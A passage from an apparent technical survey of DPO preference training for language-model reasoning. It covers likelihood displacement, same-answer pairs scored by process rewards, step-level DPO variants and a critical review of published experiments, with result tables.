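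### What happens on reasoning data

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, found that DPO made a reasoning model worse. They started from Eurus-7B-SFT, a model already trained on correct solutions to maths, programming and logic problems. They compared DPO with two other losses, KTO and NCA, on 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions plus 340,000 pairs from general chat.

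| Training | Average | MATH | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B-SFT | 46.5 | 32.6 | 20.0 |
| With DPO | 44.5 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| With KTO | 48.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 |
| With NCA | 48.1 | 34.2 | 14.4 |

DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. This reward fell for both the chosen and the rejected solutions under DPO, but kept rising for the chosen ones under KTO and NCA. A DPO run on the 70-billion-parameter model failed altogether because the rewards fell without limit.

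Yuan and colleagues suggest that displacement does more harm in reasoning than in chat because a problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones, so probability that leaves a correct solution is more likely to end up on a wrong one. This explanation is plausible and also applies to same-answer pairs. However, their evidence that the chosen reward drives performance is only that three losses rank in the same order on both measures. The solutions also came mainly from other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO on a model's own samples and nearly matched reinforcement learning, so a drop in accuracy isn't inevitable.

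In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) studied pairs of nearly identical solutions. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each one with as few changes as possible. They dropped a pair if more than 60% of the corrected solution was new, which left about 4,000 pairs. In the later stages of DPO on these pairs, the reward for rejected solutions fell steeply, while the reward for chosen ones stopped growing.

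They compared DPO with a binary loss, which scores each response on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y_w \mid x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta h(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

With DPO, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −1 and −6. The binary loss is 1.15 for the first pair of values and 1.18 for the second, so it is lower when the chosen response stays probable, though only slightly at $\beta = 0.1$. Lin and Han's preferred version moves the cut-off between good and bad responses during training.

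| Training loss | Six maths benchmarks | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Binary | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| Binary, moving cut-off | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO improved scores on Connect4, which tests whether a model can find winning moves in a board game, and on IFEval, which tests how well it follows instructions. The maths average barely changed. Near-identical pairs did no visible damage here, but training on them with DPO helped much less in maths than training with the binary loss.

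Lin and Han argue that relative ranking doesn't suit reasoning because answers are either right or wrong. That argument is weaker for same-answer pairs, since both answers are right and often one trace is only somewhat better. The binary loss would push a clumsy but valid division below its original probability, just as it would the striking-out. This loss fits best when the labels come from a check for soundness rather than from a gap on a graded score.

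### A trace that wins one pair and loses another

When a developer mixes same-answer pairs with outcome-labelled ones, the same trace can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. For example, the striking-out solution is chosen over a wrong answer but rejected in favour of the division. These labels are compatible under DPO because together they rank the division first, the striking-out solution second and the wrong answer last.

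The net push on the striking-out solution $B$ depends on its distance from the division $A$ and the wrong response $C$. With $r = \beta h$ for each whole response, the push on its log probability is:

$$\beta\big[\sigma(r_C - r_B) - \sigma(r_B - r_A)\big]$$

Before training, both terms in the brackets are 0.5, so the push is zero. In the worked example, $r_A$ is 0.21 and $r_B$ is −0.12. If the wrong response has a log-ratio of −4, then $r_C$ is −0.40, and the terms are 0.430 and 0.418. The solution $B$ gets an upward push of 0.012 times $\beta$, compared with 0.418 times $\beta$ for the division. The push is zero when $r_B$ is halfway between $r_A$ and $r_C$.

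So DPO doesn't teach the model to avoid the striking-out in this case. It settles at a middle position, which could be above or below its original probability. With more pairs, the number of wins and losses decides the initial push. The earlier example of eight responses, with its 15 outcome-labelled pairs and five same-answer pairs, gives these initial pushes, as multiples of $\beta$:

| Response | Wins | Losses | Push with all pairs | Push if only the top three win outcome pairs |
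|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.82 | 5 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Score 0.74 | 5 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Score 0.70 | 4 | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Score 0.41 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Score 0.38 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Each wrong response | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Training on all the pairs at first reinforces the 0.41 response and leaves the 0.38 response alone. If a low score means that the argument is broken, this is bad, and the developer should remove both responses from the winners. If it only means that the explanation is unclear, a push near zero is about right. A correct but clumsy solution should rank above a wrong one, and removing it from the winners discards that ranking.

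The binary loss is worse at handling a trace that is labelled good in one pair and bad in another. If the trace has one label of each kind, the loss pushes it back to its original probability. Another option is to train on the whole ranking at once instead of splitting it into pairs, as *TPO* (2024) does with lists of responses from a tree of reasoning paths.

### Keeping the chosen response probable

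The simplest remedy for displacement is to add a term that rewards the probability of the chosen response directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the 16/64 example, DPO pushes up the log probability of the chosen response with a strength of 0.042, which is $\beta$ times one minus the preference probability. The extra term adds $\alpha$ to that strength, so a weight of only 0.042 doubles it. The extra term also acts on the shared opening, where DPO exerts no push, so it corrects a drop in the chosen response's probability that comes from the opening.

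Pang and colleagues found that accuracy after the first round was 11 points higher with a likelihood term, which is the best evidence for adding one. Other results are less encouraging. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B using DPO plus a likelihood term. Its score rose from 22.0 to 24.6 on the 2024 AIME, did not improve on two other maths competitions, and fell from 83.0 to 81.5 on IFEval.

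They attribute such losses to the likelihood term, which keeps pushing at full strength even when the model already gives the text a high probability, and so weakens other abilities. The DPO term's push shrinks as the margin grows. They also found that training on chosen responses alone makes the rejected ones more likely, because the two share most of their text. In a combined loss, the DPO term counteracts this where the responses differ.

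The likelihood term suits same-answer pairs if the chosen trace is sound. DPO only requires the chosen trace to be better than the rejected one, but the likelihood term makes the whole trace more probable, including its mistakes. A developer should keep the term's weight $\alpha$ small and apply the term only to chosen traces that pass a soundness check.

Another common suggestion is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its response. This stops long responses from dominating the margin, but it doesn't prevent displacement, because both averages can still fall together. It also means that the shared opening no longer cancels when the responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 30 tokens and the rejected one has 20, the opening gets a weight of 1/30 from the chosen response and −1/20 from the rejected one, so training lowers the probability of the opening, which is also the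 start of the chosen response. When the chosen response is shorter, training raises that probability instead. For same-answer pairs, it is better to balance lengths when building the pairs, or to normalise only the text after the responses diverge.

### Leaving the answer out of the loss

A developer can stop DPO from lowering the probability of the correct answer by masking the answer in both responses, so that the loss covers only the reasoning. Masking keeps almost all of the training signal in the 16/64 example, where the margin drops from 0.33 to 0.30 and the loss rises from 0.54 to 0.55.

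Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, give a more general method, which they developed for safety training. They had found that about 15% of their model's failures combined acceptable reasoning with a harmful answer or the reverse, and ordinary DPO can't target the faulty part. Their method computes one DPO loss for the reasoning and another for the final response. A judge model scores the harmfulness of each part, and the gaps between the chosen and rejected scores, $d_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $d_{\text{answer}}$, set the weights:

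$$w_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}}, \qquad w_{\text{answer}} = \frac{d_{\text{answer}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}}$$

If the same rule used process scores on a same-answer pair, the answer gap would be 0. The reasoning would get a weight of 1 and the answer a weight of 0, which is the same as masking the answer. A judge that scored identical answers slightly differently would give the answer a nonzero weight, so applying the mask directly is simpler.

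In Hu and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B was 9.1% after ordinary DPO and 3.4% after the weighted version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 1.0% and 0.8%. These results show that separate weights can help when the two parts differ in quality, but they are not direct evidence about mathematics.

Masking works well for same-answer pairs and combines easily with outcome-labelled pairs. If the loss includes the answer only in outcome-labelled pairs, pairing the striking-out solution with a wrong response still raises the probability of 1/4 after the striking-out, while pairing it with the division lowers only the probability of the striking-out.

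The mask leaves the correct result in the loss if that result also appears before the line with the final answer. For example, if an earlier line of the trace says "strike out the sixes, so 16/64 = 1/4", DPO lowers the probability of that 1/4 too. To avoid this, the loss has to stop at the faulty step.

### Pairs of single steps

*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes Step-DPO as taking a series of correct opening steps, then raising the probability of a correct next step and lowering that of an incorrect one. When simplifying 16/64, the chosen step would be "divide both by 16" and the rejected step would be "strike out the sixes", and neither step contains the answer.

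A step pair also concentrates the training signal on the faulty step alone. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, a faulty step of 40 tokens is only 2% of the text. Ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of the other 98%, apart from any opening the two traces share, even though most of that text may be good reasoning.

*Step-Controlled DPO* takes a correct solution, keeps the first few steps, and has the model rewrite the rest at a rising temperature until it reaches a wrong answer. The loss covers only the text after the shared steps. Those steps would cancel in the ordinary DPO loss anyway, so the two losses are the same for the complete solutions. Any benefit must therefore come from how the method builds its pairs.

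That benefit is modest. The paper compares the method with ordinary DPO on about the same amount of data, using three versions of Mistral-7B. The method scored 2.0, 0.3 and 2.2 points higher on MATH, and 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1 points higher on GSM8K. The published method excludes same-answer pairs because it keeps only continuations with a wrong answer. A developer could instead keep continuations that reach the right answer but fail a soundness check. The repeated answer would then be in the loss again and would need a mask.

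*Full-Step-DPO* uses every step of the solution, with a reward for each step from a process reward model (PRM). For same-answer pairs, it needs a PRM that scores whether each step is valid, because a PRM that estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer would give the striking-out step a high reward.

Many step-level methods have the same problem because they take their labels from rollouts. A baseline in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Step-DPO on such labels. The striking-out would be labelled correct, so this method would never produce the pair. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the original Step-DPO as using stronger language models to judge the steps, which at least makes it possible to catch an invalid step that leads to the right answer.

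Weighting step pairs by their effect on success doesn't solve this. *CPL* (2024) adds estimates of each step's advantage to DPO. A step's advantage is how much better it is expected to do than the model's average step from the same point. *GPO* (2025) proves that DPO on single steps, with preferences set by the advantage $A$, has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$. If the division and the striking-out always lead to 1/4, they have equal advantages and equal weights. If one of eight rollouts after the division fails by chance, the estimated advantage of the striking-out is 0.125 higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its weight is 3.5 times that of the division.

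Step pairs for same-answer data therefore need a scorer that finds the first invalid step, and even the annotators in the physics study often disagreed about where that was. If the scorer picks too late a step, the real mistake falls in the shared opening and cancels out of the loss, so training compares two continuations of an argument that is already invalid. If it picks too early a step, training lowers the probability of a valid step.

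A step pair works best when the fault is easy to locate, as in 16/64. Like a pair of near-identical traces, it gives a precise contrast, but it doesn't repeat the same later text and answer on both sides. When the scorer can detect that a trace is unsound but can't locate the fault, it is better to use the whole trace, with the answer masked and a small likelihood term on the chosen side. With either loss, the developer should track the log probability of the chosen reasoning during training, because the loss can keep improving while that probability falls.

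## What training experiments have found

Adding same-answer pairs to outcome-labelled ones has usually raised accuracy by a point or two, but sometimes lowered it. The first direct test appears to be in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (Jiao, Qin and colleagues, 2024). Later work has mostly tested related ideas, such as whether a process score can replace the answer as the label, so there is little evidence about same-answer pairs on their own.

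### Same-answer pairs on logic questions

Jiao and colleagues worked mainly with LogiQA-v2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. One question lists rules about which of six teachers can go abroad, then asks which of four statements must be true. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on solutions written by the 70-billion-parameter version, then had the fine-tuned model write ten solutions to each of 12,567 training questions. On average, six of the ten were correct.

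To score the reasoning, they ran rollouts from partial solutions to a tenth of the questions and trained a PRM on the results. At each point in a solution, the PRM estimates the probability that at least two rollouts from there would reach the right answer. A solution's score is the product of these estimates. They paired two correct solutions if the scores differed by more than 0.5.

Rollouts can't detect the invalid step in 16/64, but they work better on multiple-choice questions. If the model makes no progress and then guesses option A, rollouts from just before the guess will end on different options, so the score will be low. Such guesses are probably common. If a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, about 22% of its correct solutions are lucky guesses.

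The table shows accuracy after training on LogiQA-v2. ReClor is another set of logic questions.

| Training | LogiQA-v2 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45.5 | 53.4 |
| DPO on outcome-labelled pairs | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| DPO on outcome-labelled and same-answer pairs | 55.5 | 61.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the outcome-labelled pairs. The same-answer pairs added 2.4 points on LogiQA-v2, or about 38 of its 1,572 test questions, and 1.3 points on ReClor. But the paper gives two other figures for the outcome-only model on LogiQA-v2, 53.9 and 54.4, so the gain there may be as small as 1.1 points. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on a test of this size. Chance could therefore easily explain a gain of 1.1 points, though it is unlikely to explain one of 2.4.

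When Jiao and colleagues trained on ReClor instead, the same-answer pairs raised accuracy on ReClor from 51.3% to 53.5%, while accuracy on LogiQA-v2 went from 47.5% to 47.4%.

The results in mathematics were mixed:

| Model | Pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Outcome-labelled | 50.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Both kinds | 52.8 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Outcome-labelled | 82.4 | 46.3 |
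| DeepSeekMath-7B | Both kinds | 82.3 | 46.8 |

The researchers suggest that Gemma-2B was too weak at MATH problems for its rollouts to give reliable scores. Another possible explanation is how they chose which version of each model to report. They chose the version of Gemma-2B by its GSM8K accuracy and the version of DeepSeekMath by its MATH accuracy, and each model improved only on the benchmark used to choose its version.

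### More pairs, shorter traces or better reasoning

The same-answer pairs made the LogiQA-v2 training set 21% larger, so the gain could have come from having more data. A test of different score margins makes this unlikely:

| Score margin δ | Same-answer pairs added | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.7 | 14,678 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 27,682 | 56.4 | 55.5 |
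| 0.3 | 46,318 | 51.4 | 50.4 |

The run with the most pairs did worst, scoring four points below the run with none. This is the clearest evidence that poorly separated same-answer pairs do harm, and it is consistent with the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found with randomly labelled ties. Only a margin of 0.5 beat outcome-labelled pairs on the test questions, so a developer who used the method with a different scorer could easily make the model worse.

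Length is harder to rule out. The score multiplies two estimates per step, one for the action the model takes and one for the resulting state. If every estimate is 0.95, a four-step solution scores 0.66 and a ten-step solution scores 0.36. The gap is just over 0.30, so the two become a pair at δ = 0.3, even though the PRM's estimates are the same for every step. At δ = 0.5, they would need a larger difference in length, such as three steps against fifteen. Many of the pairs added at the lower margin may therefore have differed in score only because of length, which might explain why they did harm.

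Jiao and colleagues noticed that the product keeps falling as solutions get longer, and regarded this as a useful penalty on redundancy. On ReClor they also removed solutions with fewer than eight steps before training, because these skipped the detailed reasoning. They do not report training on the same pairs with the shorter solution always chosen or with the order randomised, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from length or whether the order mattered at all.

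The researchers also tested the PRM scores without DPO, by fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions. Using only the highest-scoring correct solution to each question gave 48.0% on LogiQA-v2, compared with 47.8% when solutions were selected by the answer alone. On ReClor the figures were 54.2% and 52.3%. Selecting by score therefore made almost no difference on LogiQA-v2, so if the gain from same-answer pairs was real, it probably came from contrasting good solutions with worse ones.

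### Whether the reasoning improved

Accuracy is an indirect measure of reasoning, so Jiao and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare solutions from the two DPO models. They sampled 261 questions that both models had answered correctly. On each question, GPT-4 judged which solution was more reasonable, which was more concise, which was more logically consistent and which was better overall, with ties allowed.

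The judge preferred the solution from the model trained with same-answer pairs on about 67.8% of the questions. It rated that solution more concise on nearly 60% of them, but more reasonable on only 52.5%. The overall preference therefore depends partly on conciseness, which the training score had already favoured. The paper doesn't mention showing the judge each pair in both orders, the usual check for a bias towards whichever solution comes first.

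The example in the paper is not reassuring. One speaker argues that officials need a party's support to be effective, so an independent can't be an effective legislator. Another objects that the current legislator has such support and is still ineffective. The right answer, option A, is that the objector mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one.

The model trained on outcome-labelled pairs marks all four options incorrect, then answers A. The model trained on same-answer pairs writes a shorter solution, which states that the objector "does not mistakenly interpret" the first speaker's claim. This contradicts option A, but the model still answers A. Neither solution derives its answer, so a scorer checking for validity should reject both. The researchers present the second solution as an improvement, and it is easier to read and less repetitive.

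### Pairs with the labels reversed

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues tested how much it matters which response in a pair has the right answer. They used Nemotron-4B's responses to 3,500 maths problems to build four sets of pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO.

Before training, the model averaged about 71.1% on seven maths benchmarks. All four sets raised this. Correct-over-incorrect pairs did best with 73.0% and incorrect-over-incorrect pairs did worst with 71.9%. Even the pairs that labelled the wrong answer as better improved the score. On science and other technical questions, the results were:

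| Chosen | Rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

The untrained model scored 57.7 on MMLU-Pro and 55.6 on TheoremQA, the two benchmarks in this group. If the accuracy in the table is a simple average of the two, the untrained model averaged 56.65. On that assumption, training on same-answer pairs made almost no difference on these benchmarks, and the only gains came from sets in which the rejected response was wrong.

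Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, since the correctness of the answer mattered so little. But the result from the reversed pairs is as hard to explain by reasoning quality as by correctness. Wrong solutions usually contain worse reasoning, as the AIME jury study found, so if the model had learned mainly from differences in reasoning quality, training it to prefer wrong solutions should have lowered its score. The explanation could still hold if the wrong solutions in these pairs contained better reasoning than the correct ones, but the paper gives no process scores for them.

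The correct-over-correct pairs don't settle the question either, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the preferred response in each pair. If a judge ranked the responses by reasoning, the gain in maths is some evidence for using process scores. If the order was random, the gain shows that DPO can help without meaningful labels. A run with random labels would have distinguished these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report one.

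Something other than the labels may have raised all four maths scores. For each run, the researchers reported the best-performing checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which gives every trained model an advantage over the untrained one. Their learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ is low even for DPO, so the four models may all have stayed close to where they started. Two AIME competitions with 30 problems each make up two sevenths of the maths average, so differences of a point or less between single runs are weak evidence.

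Another possibility is that models learn well from text that resembles their own. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (*Shape of Thought*, 2025) found that small models could improve more at maths when fine-tuned on model-written solutions with wrong answers than on correct human-written ones. Paraphrasing the human solutions with a language model helped too. They attribute the result partly to this resemblance and partly to the valid steps that wrong solutions still contain.

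Correct answers still mattered on a harder task. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the untrained models almost always failed. Training on solutions with wrong answers raised three models' accuracy to between 16% and 21%, compared with 34% to 38% for solutions with right answers.

This explanation works less well for the reversed pairs than for fine-tuning. Nemotron-4B wrote both responses in each pair, so the rejected response should roughly cancel any benefit from familiar text in the chosen one.

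### Selecting pairs by step coherence

Lee and colleagues also tested whether process scores could reduce the amount of data needed. They used 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker s1-3B wrote the rejected one. The open model gpt-oss-120b rated each response from 1 to 5 on factuality, strategy coherence, step coherence, computational precision and signal-to-noise. Step coherence measures whether each step follows logically from the one before, without unjustified leaps or invalid transformations. Digressions and repetition lower the signal-to-noise rating.

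For each quality, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in ratings. On the four hardest maths benchmarks, training on the full set gave a score of 60%, and training on the 5,000-pair subsets came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting pairs by step coherence gave the most consistent results across subset sizes and kinds of task.

This is useful for reducing the cost of training, but it isn't strong evidence that the model learns from step coherence. The paper reports no run on 5,000 pairs drawn at random, which might have done just as well. The ratings also overlap heavily. Of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence, 87.1% were also in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence, compared with about 6% if the two ratings were unrelated. Models trained on these two subsets would therefore learn from nearly the same data.

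The subsets also aren't restricted to pairs whose responses give the same answer. By itself, s1-3B solves 4.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and s1-32B solves 55.0%, so the pairs with the widest gaps in step coherence probably include many in which only the chosen answer is right. A developer could select from same-answer pairs in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

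### Learning from weak or wrong responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that preference training can work even when the chosen response is weak, provided it is better than the rejected one. Lee and colleagues found that this also holds in mathematics. They trained Nemotron-8B, which solves 61.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, on pairs in which s1-7B, which solves only 18.5%, wrote the chosen response and s1-3B wrote the rejected one. They did not check the answers in these pairs.

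DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on outcome-labelled pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning Nemotron-8B on the s1-7B responses alone made it worse. The pairs used in *Olmo 3* also contrast a stronger model's response with a weaker model's.

The same idea applies when no sample is correct. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* cites experiments by Yao and colleagues on pairs of wrong answers, in which the chosen response was closer to being right. Training on these pairs improved results on knowledge puzzles and biography writing, and the best labelling method was to have GPT-4 judge which answer was less wrong. Like same-answer pairs, these pairs have matching outcome labels, but both responses get a 0 instead of a 1. A developer could use them for problems the model never solves, although these experiments didn't involve mathematics.

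This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), in which Pan, Cai and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses it learns from, but their own formula for the optimum of DPO shows how it can.

Suppose that a dataset draws its chosen responses from a distribution $\pi_w$ and its rejected ones from $\pi_l$, independently. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the data prefer $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and prefer $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference probabilities match these proportions, which requires

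$$\beta\big[h_\theta(x,a) - h_\theta(x,b)\big] = \log \frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Solving for the model's probabilities gives the formula:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the model's original probability of a response by the ratio of its probability among the chosen responses to its probability among the rejected ones. This moves the model toward whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Suppose a model reasons soundly 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$. The chosen responses come from a model that is sound 60% of the time, and the rejected ones from a model that is sound 30% of the time. The ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for sound responses and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for unsound ones. Training raises the odds of sound reasoning from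 4 to 14, a probability of 93%, even though both source models reason soundly less often than the original model.

Reversing the labels lowers the odds to 1.14 and the probability to 53%. The formula therefore predicts that reversed pairs do damage, at least if training gets close to the optimum. Lee and colleagues saw a small gain instead, which is another sign that something besides the labels affected their four runs.

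The formula also implies that same-answer pairs leave the probability of a wrong answer undetermined. Wrong answers never appear in these pairs, as chosen or as rejected, so their ratio is 0/0. In practice, likelihood displacement can move probability onto text that is in no pair, although a theorem in the same paper states that a response's probability won't change if the response is missing from the data.

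Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data with five responses to each prompt, ranked by a reward model. The table shows how much each score varied on the larger of their two datasets when they changed one response in each pair and kept the other fixed. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of chat responses.

| What varied | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, with the worst one rejected | 25.8–36.5 | 78.6–80.4 |
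| Rejected response, with the best one chosen | 33.6–36.5 | 79.0–80.8 |

In chat, the chosen response clearly matters more than the rejected one. On GSM8K, the only maths test, changing either response moved the score by 1.8 points, or by 0.9 on the smaller dataset, so this finding may not apply to reasoning. It also fits poorly with the evidence that imitating good solutions alone did little on LogiQA-v2 and that imitating weak ones did harm in mathematics.

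Thequality of the chosen responses may confound any benefit from same-answer pairs. Outcome-labelled pairs usually use any correct solution as the chosen response, while same-answer pairs use the better of two correct ones. Adding same-answer pairs therefore improves the average chosen response as well as introducing a contrast between correct solutions. A developer could separate the two effects by using the same high-scoring solutions as the chosen responses in the outcome-labelled pairs, then testing whether adding same-answer pairs still helps.

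### Choosing pairs by process score instead of by answer

Tu and colleagues compared process scores and outcome labels more directly in their work on iterative DPO. Before the six-round experiment that nearly matched reinforcement learning, they ran single rounds of DPO on eight responses to each MATH training problem. One version paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. Another used a process reward model (PRM) to score each response by its lowest-scoring step, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, regardless of their answers. When all eight responses were correct, both responses in the pair had the same answer.

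A third version also used wrong answers that the PRM had rated highly as rejected responses. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths benchmarks:

| Selection of pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Outcome label | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| PRM | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| PRM, plus highly rated wrong answers | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

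Labelling pairs with the process reward model (PRM) worked about as well as labelling them by outcome, even though the chosen response in a PRM-labelled pair could have a wrong answer, or both responses could have right answers. The best result for Qwen2.5-7B came from using the answers to correct the PRM's mistakes, which supports combining the two kinds of label instead of replacing one with the other.

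The researchers then ran three rounds of DPO, retraining the PRM on fresh responses each time, with DeepSeek-V3 labelling the steps. The average rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. They didn't run three rounds with outcome labels on the same model, so the improvement may come from repeating DPO rather than from the better PRM.

So a process score can select useful training pairs, but these experiments show little sign that it gives higher accuracy than checking the final answer. That isn't surprising, because outcome labels train directly for final-answer accuracy. If process scores make the reasoning sounder without changing the answers, these benchmarks would not measure the improvement.

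### Reinforcement learning on the same signal

In a second round, Jiao and colleagues started from the model they had trained with same-answer pairs, sampled new solutions and compared DPO with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO, which trains an extra model to predict future rewards. Both reinforcement learning methods combined a reward for the right answer with rewards from the PRM.

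| Second round | LogiQA-v2 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, outcome-labelled pairs | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| DPO, both kinds of pairs | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| PPO | 56.2 | 61.2 |
| GRPO | 57.3 | 61.7 |

DPO with both kinds of pairs matched GRPO. It took under 16 hours on four H100 GPUs, while the reinforcement learning runs took over 40 on the same hardware. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each reinforcement learning method, and they didn't run GRPO on the answer reward alone, so it isn't clear how much the PRM helped GRPO. The gain from same-answer pairs was smaller than in the first round, at 0.6 and 0.8 points.

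Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use a more detailed process score. GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each training problem, then compared the correct ones with the flawed ones to produce a rubric of things to do and mistakes to avoid. During training, an LLM judge checks each response against the rubric and links each item to a particular step. The text of step $k$ in response $i$ gets a training signal with two parts:

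$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \bar{d}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the answer plus a small reward for correct formatting, and $d_{i,k}$ is the rubric score of the step. Both are normalised by subtracting their average over the sampled responses and dividing by their standard deviation, which is $s$ for $r_i$ and $s_k$ for $d_{i,k}$.

Like same-answer pairs, the second term distinguishes between responses that reach the same answer by different reasoning. Suppose eight responses all simplify 16/64 to 1/4 in the required format. The first term is then 0 for every response, as in ordinary GRPO. Suppose also that one response strikes out the sixes, and the judge scores its first step lower than the first steps of the other seven, which all receive the same score. The second term is then −2.65 for that step and +0.38 for each of the other seven first steps.

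The method has no equivalent of the score margin δ. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a small gap the same weight as a large one, so seven good steps and one slightly worse step would also produce +0.38 for each good step and −2.65 for the other. The method also compares steps by position, although the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another.

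These are the average scores on six maths benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that uses only the final answer here.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric score per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Rubric scores per step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The step scores added 5.3 points to DAPO for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one. These gains are bigger than those DPO has given with same-answer pairs, but the rubrics contain information the answer-only runs didn't have, from GPT-5, a much stronger model. Giving each response a single rubric score controls for much of that difference, and the step scores still beat it by 3.57 and 2.75 points. Xie and colleagues didn't test DPO with the same rubrics, so the results don't show whether the advantage over DPO comes from the rubrics, from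 scoring individual steps or from learning on fresh samples.

They also report that the share of responses with a correct answer and no faulty step rose from 34.5% with one rubric score per response to 46.7% with step scores. These percentages come from a single attempt at the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with an LLM judging the steps:

| Training | Correct answer, all steps sound | Correct answer, a faulty step | Responses judged |
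|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric score per response | 10 | 2 | 29 |
| Rubric scores per step | 14 | 0 | 30 |

Half of the increase comes from solving two more problems, and the rest depends on two faulty traces. If those two traces had been distributed at random among the 26 correct responses, both would have been in the first row about 20% of the time. The accuracy gains are convincing, but the evidence that correct answers now come from sounder reasoning is weak.

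### Where DPO is used now

For problems with checkable answers, DPO now mostly supplements reinforcement learning. Some developers of general-purpose models still use it, and research groups with few GPUs use it in place of reinforcement learning. For example, Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO in less than a day on four A800 GPUs, while a comparable reinforcement learning run took a day and a half on 32 H100 GPUs.

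The same researchers warn that DPO explores too little to keep improving a model over long training. In each round it learns from a fixed set of responses, so it can't reinforce a better method until the model writes one and a new round begins. Running more rounds reduces this problem but makes DPO more like reinforcement learning, which also needs fresh samples and scores.

Pairs in which both responses give the same answer and are ranked by their reasoning are rarer still. The 2026 systems that use them, such as the phone agent *CoME* and the model that evaluates generated images and videos, are specialised. For the general-purpose model Kimi k1.5, developers ranked correct responses by length instead.

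## Scoring how the reasoning proceeds versus what it says

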